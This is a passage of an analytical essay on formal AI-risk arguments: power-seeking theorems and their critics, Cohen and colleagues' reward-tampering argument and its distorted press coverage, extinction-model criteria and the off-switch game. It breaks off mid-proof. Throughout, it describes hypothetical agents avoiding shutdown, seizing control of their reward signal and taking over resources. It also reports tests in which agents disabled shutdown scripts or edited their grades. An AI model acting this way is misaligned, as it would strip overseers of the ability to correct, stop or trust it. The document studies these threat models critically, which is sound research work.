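The theorem does not need a random draw. Any three different rewards, say 3, 1 and 0, can be assigned to A, B and C in six ways. Going left is optimal in the two where A gets the 3, and going right is optimal in the other four. Going right can never be optimal in fewer assignments than going left. If going left is optimal, A has the highest reward, so swapping the rewards of A and B moves the highest reward to B and makes going right optimal. Different assignments stay different after the swap, so each assignment that favors left has its own partner that favors right.

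The swap works because the left-hand path has a copy on the right. If we relabel A as B, the agent can do on the right everything it could do on the left. Turner and colleagues call this kind of match an environmental symmetry. Their theorems apply only where the larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one.

### What "most" and "tend" mean

"Most reward functions" has a precise meaning in the paper. The permutations of a reward function are the different ways of assigning the same rewards to the states. One action is better than another for "most" reward functions if, whichever reward function we start from, it is strictly better under at least as many permutations as the other is. "Tend" means the same thing, and does not refer to how often anything happens or to what training is likely to produce.

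Ties don't count, and the margin can be small. With rewards of 1, 1 and 0, there are three arrangements. Going right is strictly better in one, and the other two are ties. Turner and colleagues compare the count to a vote among permutations, and point out in a footnote that this gives every permutation equal weight, although people may be more likely to specify some than others.

The shutdown result concerns an agent that maximizes its average reward over an endless future. Such an agent tends not to settle in any particular state that it could occupy forever, as long as it could settle elsewhere. Modelers usually represent shutdown as a single state with no exit, so the agent tends to avoid it. In Pac-Man, a player caught by the ghosts enters a "game over" state, while a surviving player can still reach thousands of other outcomes. Staying alive is therefore better under most possible reward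 functions, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real score.

By the same result, a robot tends not to stand forever on any particular spot in a room. Fewer reward functions favor shutdown than favor the alternatives because shutdown is one state among many, and the same is true of each spot on the floor. The proof doesn't rely on any other feature of shutdown.

### Agents that are not optimal

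Trained systems are rarely optimal, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge, but Turner and Tadepalli (2022) showed in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that the argument doesn't need optimality. It is enough that the decision procedure is *retargetable*, which roughly means that permuting the rewards can switch its choice from the smaller set of options to the larger one. As in the swapping proof, every assignment of rewards that leads to the smaller set must have its own partner that leads to the larger set. If each has *n* partners that it shares with no other, at least *n* times as many assignments lead to the larger set.

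Many decision procedures pass this test, including some that make random errors and some that settle for a good enough result. An agent that always heads for the lowest reward passes too. Among the three endings, the lowest reward is at B or C in four of the six assignments, so this agent also tends to go right.

That makes the result more general and answers the objection that no AI is optimal. But the perverse agent usually goes right because two of the three endings are on that side, which shows that the tendency has little to do with wanting power. Retargetability relaxes the assumption about how agents decide, but the result is still a count over reward functions. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that different rewards would train different internal goals into advanced agents, so the theory would apply to those agents, but they label this idea as speculation.

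The permutations in these results include reward functions that no developer would use. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, narrowed the range to goals that fit an agent's training. Their example is CoinRun, a game in which the agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the end of the level, so the agent's behavior fit the goals of reaching the coin and reaching the end equally well. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

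Krakovna and Kramar consider all the reward functions under which the agent's behavior in training was optimal, and assume the agent learns one of them at random. They then put it in a new situation, from which it can't return to any state it visited in training, and let it choose whether to shut down. Training didn't determine the rewards of these new states, so permuting those rewards always gives another reward function that fits the training.

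In this model, the agent collects the reward for shutdown once but can collect the reward for some other states repeatedly. Suppose there are *n* such states and the agent is patient enough. If a goal makes shutdown optimal, the shutdown state must have a higher reward than any of the *n*. Swapping its reward with that of any one of them produces a goal that makes avoiding shutdown optimal. Each goal that favors shutdown therefore has *n* counterparts that don't, so, ignoring ties, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, or 90% if there are nine such states.

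The random choice of goal is one of six simplifying assumptions that Krakovna and Kramar list and would like others to relax. The theorem depends mostly on this assumption, and CoinRun is evidence against it. A goal picked at random from those that fit the training would assign arbitrary rewards in the unfamiliar levels, so the agent might stop anywhere. The real agent ran to the end, as it had in training. Training had therefore shaped what it did in the new levels, though not as its developers intended. This is worrying for a different reason from the theorem's, but it could also be reassuring, because an agent that carries old habits into new situations might also carry over a habit of accepting shutdown.

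### From useful to catastrophic

The philosopher David Thorstad has written the most detailed critique of these theorems. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, separates three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence often run together:

- *Goal realization*: certain things, such as power, would improve an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of goals.
- *Goal pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
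- *Catastrophic goal pursuit*: they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Thorstad notes that money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Very few people who want money want to rule the world. The argument that AI will cause a catastrophe depends on the claim that AI systems would seek power to a catastrophic degree, but informal defenses of instrumental convergence often establish only that power would be useful to them.

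The 2021 theorem does somewhat better. An agent's reward function already includes everything it cares about, so if keeping its options open is optimal, the agent does keep them open. The theorem therefore establishes that the agent pursues this modest aim for most permutations of its reward function. But it cannot give weight to scruples, because a reward function that makes robbery very bad is only one permutation, and most of the others attach that very low reward to something else.

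Thorstad's 2024 paper makes five objections. The first, *premise shifting*, is that the theorems prove something other than catastrophic goal pursuit. This seems plainly right. Turner and colleagues prove results about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, but only conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They say they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers others.

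*Designer neutrality* is the objection that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who build the agent. Thorstad's best illustration comes from an older model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares (2015), in which an agent moves resources between regions of the universe to maximize its total utility. If the agent is indifferent to a region, it will strip that region of resources whenever this gains it more utility elsewhere. If it cares about the region, but by no more than *c*, it will still do so when the gain elsewhere exceeds *c*.

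This is closer to catastrophe than anything in the 2021 paper, because humanity might live in the stripped region. But the conclusion depends on how much the agent cares about each region, which the model takes as given. If designers make the agent care most about the human region, it will move resources into that region. The theorem doesn't address the serious question of whether designers can reliably do this.

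Two more of the objections concern the agent's mind. The *wise fool problem* is that the models use crude tools to represent the thinking of an agent that is supposed to be intelligent enough to overpower humanity. *Amorality* is the objection that the agents lack moral understanding or motivation. These objections are weaker because Turner and Tadepalli's result covers many ways of making decisions, and a sophisticated reasoner can still have bad goals.

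Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that even existing systems understand morality. As evidence, he reports asking GPT-4o, by then an old language model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly. The model refused to consider giving everyone tumors to speed up the research. This shows that it could produce the right moral reasons in a chat, but it is weak evidence of what an agent would do during a long task. Thorstad also distinguishes understanding morality from being motivated by it.

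### Counting sheep

The remaining objection, *threat durability*, is that the danger might be easy to fix. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough to contain a copy of every other set of options, the theorem implies that agents tend to go there.

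The same thing happens in the example with three endings. If we replace A with three endings that differ only in which sheep the agent counts, and draw rewards for all five endings independently, the probability that going left is optimal rises from 1/3 to 3/5.

A defender of the theorem could accept this, in which case adding states to the shutdown option would solve the problem. Or the defender could reply that a sensible agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally. Thorstad is right to have some sympathy with that reply, but it gives up the idea that the number of states determines what agents tend to do. Dreamland is not a very promising safety measure, but it is a damaging robustness check on the theorem, because the answer changes with how finely the modeler divides up the same outcome.

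A similar problem arises if each state includes a complete log of the agent's chosen actions and the log continues even after shutdown. The shutdown branch then has as many possible futures as any other, so counting futures no longer favors survival. Turner has accepted that instrumental convergence disappears for most reward functions in such an environment. He replies that people would give an agent structured goals rather than random preferences over logs. His reply is sensible, but it depends on a claim about real goals, and the symmetry of the environment provides no evidence for that claim.

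In the 2026 paper, Thorstad reduces the list to three, keeping premise shifting and threat durability and adding *motivational inertness*. An agent that values shutdown at 3 and nothing else above 2 will shut down. Many permutations of those values would make it avoid shutdown, but the agent acts on the values it has. The permutations matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them, which depends on its training. Nobody thinks that a person who values helping an old lady at 1 and robbing her at −100 could just as easily have had those values reversed.

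Thorstad also draws on narrower results on the same question by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow. By Thorstad's account, Gallow finds that if we assume little about an agent's designers, only a few aims are convergent: preserving options, preserving its current goals, and leaving less of the future to chance. Disempowering humanity might even reduce an agent's options, since it would have fewer others to interact with.

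Gallow also warns that some definitions of power guarantee that it is useful, which makes the convergence claim trivial. The 2021 paper's definition avoids this problem. In an example in the paper's appendix, one move leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, but the first move is optimal for only a third of reward functions. For the rest, going through the more powerful state is a detour.

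### A partial defense

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, replied to both critics and looked for what is right in the idea. Tarsney's agent maximizes expected utility in a decision tree with a finite number of outcomes. Its utilities are random, in a way that favors no outcome in advance and rules out no set of preferences except indifference among all outcomes. Each option gives the agent a set of *lotteries*, the probability distributions over outcomes that the agent could bring about after choosing that option.

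If one option offers every lottery that another does, plus others, an agent with random preferences is more likely to choose the first. If the extra lotteries surround the smaller set, as when more money improves the chances of every project, the agent is almost certain to choose the first option, and will even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get it. Survival roughly fits this pattern. An agent that survives could do nothing, which would have much the same effect as being destroyed, so surviving takes no options away.

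This is more general than the 2021 theorem in some respects, since it doesn't require rewards that add up over time. But an action isn't more likely to be chosen merely because it offers a larger set of lotteries. In one of Tarsney's examples, going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers a choice between two lotteries, with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 or 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. An agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 goes up, and one with the opposite preference goes down. The two preferences are equally likely, so the agent is as likely to go up as down, despite the extra choice.

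Tarsney concedes that one real option seldom makes available everything that another does, because most choices close off something. Often the options can't be ranked by power at all, and then the results predict nothing. Tarsney argues that they predict more about agents that have a chance at absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent that could bring about almost anything can reach the lotteries offered by almost every other option.

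That matters because people worry about this case most. Even here, the conclusion depends on how the modeler describes the outcomes. An agent that has taken over the world could hand it back, but could no longer bring about a world in which nobody had taken over. If the agent cares about that difference, taking over has eliminated one of its options. Tarsney does not defend the full argument for catastrophe and is unsure how much weight to give it.

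### What the theorems refute

The best case for these theorems is that they show a lack of human-like drives doesn't guarantee that a machine will accept being switched off. The agents in the models have rewards and options but no instincts or fear, and many of them still avoid shutdown. This refutes the popular reassurance that machines won't seek power because evolution never gave them an instinct for dominance or survival. The refutation is a counterexample to a universal claim, on the bottom rung of the ladder, so it needs no evidence about real AI.

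Defenders can also argue from ignorance. Developers can't reliably tell what goals a trained network has, so they must allow for many possibilities, and the theorems suggest they should lean toward expecting power-seeking. Turner and colleagues grant that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. This is a good reason not to assume that shutdown will be easy. But the argument doesn't yield a probability, because developers are not completely ignorant. If they test their agents and discard the ones that go right, the remaining agents are no longer a fair sample of all permutations, and the theorem can't be used to work out how much the testing has changed the odds.

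Critics can also overreach. Even if Thorstad's objections succeed, they show only that certain arguments don't establish catastrophic goal pursuit, not that AI systems will be safe. An agent could still seek power for reasons that none of these models include.

Researchers ran many tests of real agents in 2025 and 2026. Such tests can establish that a particular system did a particular thing, which no theorem can. If an agent disables the script meant to switch it off, that shows the behavior is possible, but it doesn't confirm the theorem's mechanism. The agent might have learned to finish tasks no matter what because training rewarded finished tasks, or it might be imitating stories about rebellious machines. As with Schelling's maps, different causes can produce the same behavior. The theorem's mechanism would gain support if resistance grew with the number of options that shutdown removed,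 across agents with many different goals. An agent that complies with shutdown doesn't refute the theorem either, because the theorem allows for reward functions that favor shutdown.

### How the claim grew

People tend to leave out the conditions when they summarize the theorem, even if they know it well. The abstract of Turner and Tadepalli's sequel states that in fully observable environments, where the agent can see the whole state, most reward functions have an optimal policy that seeks power, but it does not mention the symmetries. Krakovna and Kramar write that existing results show that most reward functions give reinforcement learning agents an incentive to seek power. They omit both the symmetries and the word "optimal", though they add immediately that a trained agent may not learn to optimize its reward.

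The 2021 paper itself moves quickly from its model to claims about the real world. Its discussion section considers a real agent whose designers want to switch it off, and states that "average-optimal agents would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible." But the model includes nobody for the agent to stop, and an agent in it avoids shutdown only by not moving into the shutdown state. The last paragraph of the paper's conclusion states that the results "do not mathematically *prove* that hypothetical superintelligent AI agents will seek power." Many readers probably remembered the title instead of this caveat. One influential critic of AI safety apparently thought an early version had formalized instrumental convergence in general.

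Turner's view has changed since then. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, a 2022 essay, he argued that trained agents do not, in general, adopt reward as their goal. In reinforcement learning, reward is a signal that changes the network by strengthening whatever computations came before it. Turner points out that if reward always became the learner's goal, a learning algorithm could force a person to become a drug addict. The essay also counts against the argument that a capable AI would seize control of its own reward.

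If Turner is right, a theorem about reward functions is not yet a theorem about the goals of trained agents. A footnote in the final online version of the 2021 paper now states the assumption that reward functions reasonably describe a trained agent's goals, which is only sometimes true. Turner has since written that the original paper strongly confused reward functions with agents' goals, and that optimal policies are a misleading way to think about AI alignment. The proofs are unaffected, and he remains proud of the paper within its scope. By September 2024, he was less pessimistic about technical AI alignment and attributed most of the remaining risk to misuse.

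## An idealized reward-seeking agent and the claim that AI will likely end humanity

The power-seeking theorems cover many possible goals. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) studies an agent whose only goal is to collect as much reward as it can. It argues that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably seize control of the signal that delivers its reward, and that people would probably lose the resulting competition for resources. AI Magazine published the paper on August 29, 2022, and a Vice headline that September described it as saying that AI "will eliminate humanity."

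### A box, a camera and a sheet of paper

A reinforcement learning agent acts, receives rewards, and learns which actions bring more of them. Designers hope that if they reward only good outcomes, the agent will learn to produce good outcomes. But nobody can measure precisely how good an outcome is. Cohen and colleagues assume this difficulty away by imagining a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the box, and the agent's reward is whatever number the camera records.

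The agent has to work out what its reward depends on. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen describes two hypotheses that would occur to it. The reward could equal the number on the box, which is the *distal* hypothesis, or the number the camera records, which is the *proximal* hypothesis.

Suppose the agent initially considers the distal hypothesis 100 times as likely as the proximal one. As long as nothing blocks the camera, both hypotheses predict the same reward, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds are still 100 to 1 after a million readings. Then the agent holds a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera while the box shows 0.3. The distal hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.3, and the proximal hypothesis predicts 1. The agent receives 1, which refutes the distal hypothesis. No experiment could refute the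 proximal hypothesis, because the reward always comes through the camera.

Whether this experiment is worthwhile depends on how many steps remain and how likely the agent thinks the proximal hypothesis is. Suppose the agent normally gets 0.5 per step and could get 1 per step by controlling what the camera sees. With a million steps left and a 1-in-101 chance that the proximal hypothesis is right, the expected gain is roughly 5,000 units of reward, and the experiment gives up at most one step's reward. With only five steps left, the expected gain is about 0.02, which may be less than the reward given up. Even with a million steps left, the experiment isn't worthwhile if the agent thinks the distal hypothesis is a billion times as likely as the proximal one.

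An agent that has done the experiment will try to keep a 1 in front of the camera for as long as possible. People would object and switch it off, so a good plan has to take away their power to do so. Asteroids or cosmic rays might also damage the camera, and using more energy can always reduce such risks a little further. In the podcast, Cohen imagines the agent raising its chance of a million years of maximal reward from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷. If the agent would lose all of that reward by failing, the improvement adds about 0.9 years of reward on average. The agent has no better use for the energy, but people need some of it to grow food.

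The podcast's host asked why the agent wouldn't just hack its own code, which sounds easier than taking over the world. Cohen answered that people would shut down an agent that did only that, so it would still need to take over to keep its reward. This reply is persuasive for an agent that maximizes reward into the distant future, but one that maximizes only the next hour's reward might stop at the hack.

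### Six assumptions

The argument rests on six numbered assumptions. The first four lead to the experiment, and the last two are needed for the catastrophe.

| Assumption | What kind of claim it is | A case where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its unknown environment at least as well as people do | Empirical, and partly a definition of "advanced" | An agent that succeeds without asking where its reward comes from |
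| 2. It is likely to understand the costs and benefits of learning, and to act rationally on them | Mathematical for an ideal maximizer, empirical for a real agent | An agent designed to be pessimistic |
| 3. It is not likely to have a large built-in bias towards the distal hypothesis | Empirical | An agent that has only ever played chess |
| 4. An experiment to separate the hypotheses costs little according to both | Empirical | An agent that plans only a few steps ahead |
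| 5. If no conceivable theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it | A judgment about what is possible | An agent sealed in a room with its operator |
| 6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less-than-optimal opponent, if winning is possible | Close to a definition of "sufficiently advanced" | None, unless AI never becomes that capable |

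The mathematics is in the steps between these assumptions, which are not themselves mathematical axioms in the ordinary sense. Those steps include the odds staying at 100 to 1 and the value of an experiment to an ideal maximizer. Whether anyone will build an agent that fits the description is an empirical question, which we can't settle with an argument about a box and a camera.

Cohen later estimated how likely each assumption was to fail, deliberately erring on the side of optimism, and gave the second a 40% chance of failing for at least 40% of extremely advanced agents. That was the highest estimate, but Cohen warned readers not to infer real doubts from how the estimates ranked. Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes one design that breaks the second assumption. The agent judges each plan by the worst result that any of its reasonably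 plausible hypotheses predicts. The distal hypothesis predicts a poor result from tampering because tampering wouldn't satisfy people, so the agent never tries the experiment.

The third assumption looks like the least certain of the six because researchers have no good theory of which hypotheses a trained network tends to learn. Cohen grants that a chess agent would hardly consider that it is on Earth, inside a computer that evaluates its games, but expects an agent that works in the real world to model cameras and computers anyway. That is reasonable, but there are possibilities other than the two hypotheses. For example, the CoinRun agent learned to run to the end of the level, which was neither what its designers wanted nor an attempt to control the reward signal.

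Researchers also dispute whether an advanced agent would pursue reward at all. In an essay on reward published the same year, Turner denies that trained agents generally do. Cohen replies that agents can't do some tasks well without pursuing it. For example, an agent that plays an endless series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each, has to use its first few attempts at each game to find out what earns reward. Cohen has acknowledged that the first assumption was meant to cover this but doesn't make it clear.

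Cohen is right that such an agent must investigate what counts as success. But it might investigate the score within each game and have no interest in the machinery that reports the score. One critic described a monk who knows that a drug would feel more rewarding than meditation but refuses it because it would change what the monk cares about. The example shows that a person can understand a reward without pursuing it, but not how often a machine would do the same.

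Changing the agent's design can change the conclusion too. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes agents that judge outcomes by an estimate of how good they are instead of by a reward signal. Such an agent has no reason to cover the camera, because doing so doesn't improve the outcome by that estimate. The problem can return if the agent recognizes objects poorly, since it may mistake a picture of a good outcome for the real thing. Hutter, who helped write the warning, also wrote *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) with Everitt, which describes changes to the learning objective that remove the incentive to tamper.

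Cohen later noticed that the argument also has to assume the experiment is possible. If the agent stops seeing its rewards after training, no experiment can separate the two hypotheses, so the agent has to act on both. In the box example, a sufficiently capable agent would put a 1 in front of the camera and protect it, while also devoting vast resources to raising the number on the box. Cohen says the fourth assumption covers this case on a technicality, because an impossible experiment can be treated as infinitely expensive.

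Evidence from current language models bears on the argument only indirectly. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) distinguishes exploiting a badly designed reward from *wireheading*, which is tampering with how the reward is measured. A coding agent exploits a badly designed reward if it writes a program to pass only the visible tests, and it wireheads if it edits its own grade. As with the shutdown tests, seeing an agent edit its grade wouldn't confirm the argument's mechanism, in which the agent compares two hypotheses about its reward and then competes with people for energy.

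### How the conditions fell away

The paper's abstract exists in two versions. The one on the journal's website introduces "a formal idealized agent" but mentions no assumptions, while the one in the British Library's catalogue qualifies Cohen and colleagues' argument with the phrase "Given a few assumptions." Both state that an agent may tamper with its reward, but neither mentions extinction.

Cohen drew attention to the larger claim on Twitter, writing that "an existential catastrophe is not just possible, but likely." The sentence began "Under the conditions we have identified." It is a fair summary of the paper if readers keep both parts, but the condition is easy to drop, and the prediction of catastrophe makes a good headline.

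The researchers' own article for The Conversation reverses the order. Near the top, they write that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would likely be incompatible with human survival, but they don't mention the "handful of plausible assumptions" until several paragraphs later. Halfway through the explanation, they admit that it may start to feel like a lot of assumptions and ask readers to notice how plausible each one is. That is poor advice for judging a chain of assumptions, because several plausible claims can easily be implausible together. They do state the last two assumptions openly, just before concluding that no energy would be left for us.

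*Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, from the University of Oxford's press office, summarized the logic more carefully than most of the journalists did, and arguably more carefully than the researchers had in The Conversation. Its first paragraph states that the AI in question does not yet exist and that the danger is "subject to several assumptions." The article later adds that the step from tampering to competition for resources needs two assumptions.

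Vice's headline, "Google Deepmind Researcher Co-Authors Paper Saying AI Will Eliminate Humanity," dropped the paper's conditions and changed "likely" to "will." The opening paragraph, which beSpacific reproduces in a post of the same title, restored "likely" but not the conditions. It also reported that researchers "have now concluded" this, and the word "now" made an "if... then" argument sound like news about the world. According to the extracts in Slashdot's post, also of the same title, Vice did warn at the end that the scenario depends on many assumptions, almost all of which the paper calls "contestable or conceivably avoidable." Vice also introduced the paper by describing generative adversarial networks, a type of image generator, although the paper is about reinforcement learning.

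Other outlets followed the same pattern. Tangermann, in *Google and Oxford Scientists Publish Paper Claiming AI Will "Likely" Annihilate Humankind*, opened with the unconditional claim and reached "if these assumptions hold true" only in the last lines. The middle of the article quoted the full tweet, including its condition, which contradicted the opening. Felton (2022), in *Google Deepmind Scientist Warns AI Existential Catastrophe "Not Just Possible, But Likely"*, quoted the tweet below the headline but started at "our conclusion", leaving out the words that made it conditional.

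That last headline also credited the quotation to the wrong person. Cohen, then a doctoral student at Oxford, wrote it. The DeepMind scientist was Marcus Hutter, who also had a post at the Australian National University, and the paper listed both affiliations. According to Vice's *DeepMind Says It Had Nothing to Do With Research Paper*, DeepMind said the paper named the company in "error" and that Hutter had contributed only as a university academic. The company declined to say whether it agreed with the conclusions.

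Cohen also asked Vice for a correction. Vice kept the headline because its policy was to change one only for a factual error. The words about a DeepMind researcher were literally true, although they made the paper sound like the company's work. But "Saying AI Will Eliminate Humanity" was a factual error about the paper's claim, so Vice had grounds for a correction under its own policy, though not on the point DeepMind raised. DeepMind's denial is not evidence of whether the argument is sound, and it does not show that the company thought extinction impossible. In 2025, Google DeepMind published its own paper warning of threats that could "permanently destroy humanity", as Nolan (2025) reported in *Google DeepMind 145-page paper predicts AGI will match human skills by 2030*.

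Some readers dismissed the paper as quickly as others had believed it. One Slashdot commenter had skimmed it and counted one equation, three lines of pseudocode and no supporting code. That is good reason to doubt that the paper proves AI will end humanity, but an argument made in words can still be sound. Another commenter gave the familiar reassurance that machines didn't evolve an instinct for self-preservation. Cohen's agent doesn't need that instinct, because it protects itself and its camera only because a broken camera delivers no reward.

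### From assumptions to a probability

A conditional result doesn't include probabilities for its assumptions, so anyone who wants a numerical estimate of the risk has to supply them. Suppose a reader gives the first of the six assumptions a 90% chance of being true, and each later one a 90% chance if all the earlier ones are true. The chance that all six are true is then 0.9⁶, or about 53%. At 80% each, it is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. A reader can therefore find every assumption convincing and still have good reason to think that at least one is false.

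Even those figures overstate the probability of catastrophe *by this route*. Most of the assumptions, like the conclusion, contain a word like "likely" or "probably", so all six could hold without a catastrophe. If catastrophe has an 80% chance when all six hold, the figures fall to about 43% and 21%.

As estimates of the total risk, though, they may be too low, because a catastrophe could happen for some other reason. The full sum is

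P(catastrophe) = P(all hold) × P(catastrophe if all hold) + P(some fail) × P(catastrophe if some fail)

If the chance of catastrophe when at least one assumption fails is 20%, the totals become about 52% and 36%. If a critic then completely refutes one of the assumptions, the risk falls to 20%, not to zero. The argument about the box doesn't help estimate that 20%, since it covers only cases where all the assumptions hold.

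The researcher Quintin Pope, whom Turner quotes in the essay on reward, has suggested that an AI that doesn't care about reward might still take control of the reward button, to stop people from using it to change the AI's values. Showing that AI systems don't pursue reward therefore removes one reason to expect tampering, but ruling out tampering would require a separate argument.

Cohen went on to put a number on the total risk in an essay for a prize offered by the Future Fund, which was asking about the chance of an AI catastrophe if people deploy artificial general intelligence by 2070. The essay adds up the ways humanity might survive, each with a probability that Cohen considered generous:

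- Governments ban dangerous agents everywhere that matters and enforce the ban: 20%.
- One group or a small coalition stops everyone else, using spyware, conventional weapons or less advanced AI: 15%.
- Such a group does the same with a very advanced AI that avoids one of the six assumptions: 13%.
- Fewer than ten developers ever run such agents carelessly: 3%.
- Many do, but at least one assumption fails for every agent they run: 10%.

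Together, these account for at most 61%, the total if no two of them overlap, which leaves a risk of at least 39%. Cohen claimed a risk above 35%.

The 2022 paper bears on only the last of the five numbers. The first three, which make up 48 of the 61 points, are guesses, perhaps sensible ones, about politics and war. For the ban, Cohen estimated a 60% chance of a suitable law in the United States, 75% in China and 90% in the European Union, and then gave worldwide enforcement a 20% chance.

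The result is also very sensitive to the last number. If it were 49% instead of 10%, the five numbers would add up to 100%, and the minimum risk would fall from 39% to zero. If six assumptions each have a 90% chance of being true, there is a 47% chance that at least one is false. If a false assumption failed for every agent at once, that 47% would replace Cohen's 10%, and the minimum risk would fall to about 2%.

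Cohen's number is so low because one agent that satisfies all six assumptions could be enough for a catastrophe, and the essay's scenario has at least ten developers. If each had an independent 53% chance of building such an agent, the chance that at least one did would be above 99.9%. Even at 26% each, it would be about 95%. But the chances are unlikely to be independent. If training doesn't produce reward-seekers, for example, none of the ten developers will get one. This kind of correlation keeps the chance of at least one dangerous agent close to 53% or 26%. The estimate therefore depends on how much advanced agents will differ from one another, which none of the numbered assumptions addresses.

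The essay also drops the paper's qualification that catastrophe would be *likely* rather than certain. Cohen writes that if people build agents that satisfy the assumptions, then "as the paper shows, we would not survive this." Cohen also says that professional computer scientists certified the argument as valid, on the grounds that it passed peer review. Several early readers objected that peer review does not certify validity. Even if it did, it would certify only the step from the assumptions to the conclusion, and most of the essay's probabilities concern other things.

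### What an informative model would need

The paper by Cohen and colleagues describes a world with power stations, keyboards and people who can be tricked, but argues mostly in words. Models that can be solved exactly tend to leave out such details. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) ask whether a model could be both detailed enough and exactly solvable.

They start from *Goodhart's law*, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Their extreme version is the hypothesis that almost any goal would lead to human extinction if an AI pursued it without limit. They take no position on whether this is true or whether any real AI could pursue a goal that far.

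The method is easiest to follow in the rocket example. Bob tells Alice that her rocket will miss the Moon because it points at where the Moon is now, and the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket arrives. To test this argument, a model needs a Moon that moves, but it doesn't have to be accurate. If the Moon stays still, even a mathematically elegant model can't show whether Bob is right.

Kovarik and colleagues apply the same test to a common argument for extinction. The argument has four steps: people can't specify their values perfectly; an AI with a slightly wrong goal has reasons to take the world apart for resources; people depend on that world to survive; and a powerful enough AI can get around any restrictions. Each step sets a condition on what a model must contain, and a fifth condition concerns how the modeler chose the model.

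| What the model needs | An example without it |
|---|---|
| Things people care about, such as happiness or harm, are not basic building blocks | A game with two actions labeled "help" and "harm" |
| The agent can change or dismantle almost anything | A virtual conference venue whose furniture is inert |
| Some outcomes represent human extinction | A boat-racing video game in which the worst result is a crash |
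| The agent has at least one way around restrictions: flexible agents or other powerful processes to work through, copies of itself, restrictions it can physically reach, or effects its designer didn't know about | A model of the Earth built inside Minecraft |
| The modeler chose it as a reasonably accurate picture of the subject | Chess, as a model of a medieval war |

These conditions are necessary for a model to be informative, but not sufficient. For a rigorous proof, Kovarik and colleagues also require that a team of outstanding experts be able to find the agent's near-optimal strategies and show that they are near-optimal. Simple Markov decision processes and some versions of poker meet this requirement. The real world does not, although it meets all five conditions in the table.

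Simple models are solvable largely because they leave out the conditions in the table. The earlier example with three endings has no people who could go extinct and no way to dismantle anything. The magic box deliberately avoids the first condition by treating the goodness of the world as a number that the box can read. That is legitimate because Cohen and colleagues are making a different argument, that the reward signal causes trouble even when people can specify their values perfectly. The rest of their argument concerns the real world, where the other conditions hold but nobody can calculate the agent's best strategy, so they have to rely on assumptions like the fifth and sixth instead.

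Kovarik and colleagues suspect that each condition makes a model harder to solve, and that a model that meets all of them may be too complex to analyze rigorously. Experiments might not help either, since testing what extremely powerful AI does could require building it. They conclude that the risk of extinction, if real, might be "invisible" to current scientific methods.

They offer this as a possibility and don't prove it. Their conditions come from one argument for extinction, although they expect similar conditions to apply to other arguments. They also allow that researchers could split the question into parts and study each with a manageable model. This qualification matters because researchers can test whether an agent tampers with its reward, copies itself or evades a restriction using systems far too weak to threaten anyone. But such tests can't establish whether the parts would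 combine to cause extinction at a level of capability that nobody has observed.

A small solvable model therefore can't demonstrate that AI will cause extinction or that it is safe, because a model without people, resources or ways around restrictions doesn't test the argument for extinction. Skeptics also can't infer much from the absence of a rigorous model of extinction. If such a model would be too hard to solve whether or not the danger is real, its absence is about equally probable either way, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the odds should stay roughly where they were.

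## The off-switch game and the claim that an uncertain AI will accept shutdown

Some stylized models are reassuring, and the best known of these is about a robot with an off switch. The computer scientist Stuart Russell sums up the usual argument that a robot will resist shutdown in the line "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." His remedy is to build robots that aim to satisfy human preferences but are unsure what those preferences are. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned this idea into a small mathematical model. Russell, who co-wrote the paper, has since used the model to argue that AI can be "provably beneficial."

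### Act, switch off or wait

A robot is considering an action that would be worth U to a person, where U may be positive or negative. The person knows U but can't write down all their preferences, so the robot has only a probability distribution over U. Its goal is to make the person as well off as possible, and it has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing the person, which is worth U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
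- It can propose the action and wait. The person then either allows the action, which is worth U, or switches the robot off, which is worth 0.

Suppose the robot thinks U is +10 with probability 60% and −10 with probability 40%. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a rational person allows the action when it is worth +10 and stops it when it is worth −10. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

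The general proof is just as short. A rational person picks the better of U and 0, so waiting is worth the average of max(U, 0). Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least U and at least 0. The same must be true of the averages, so

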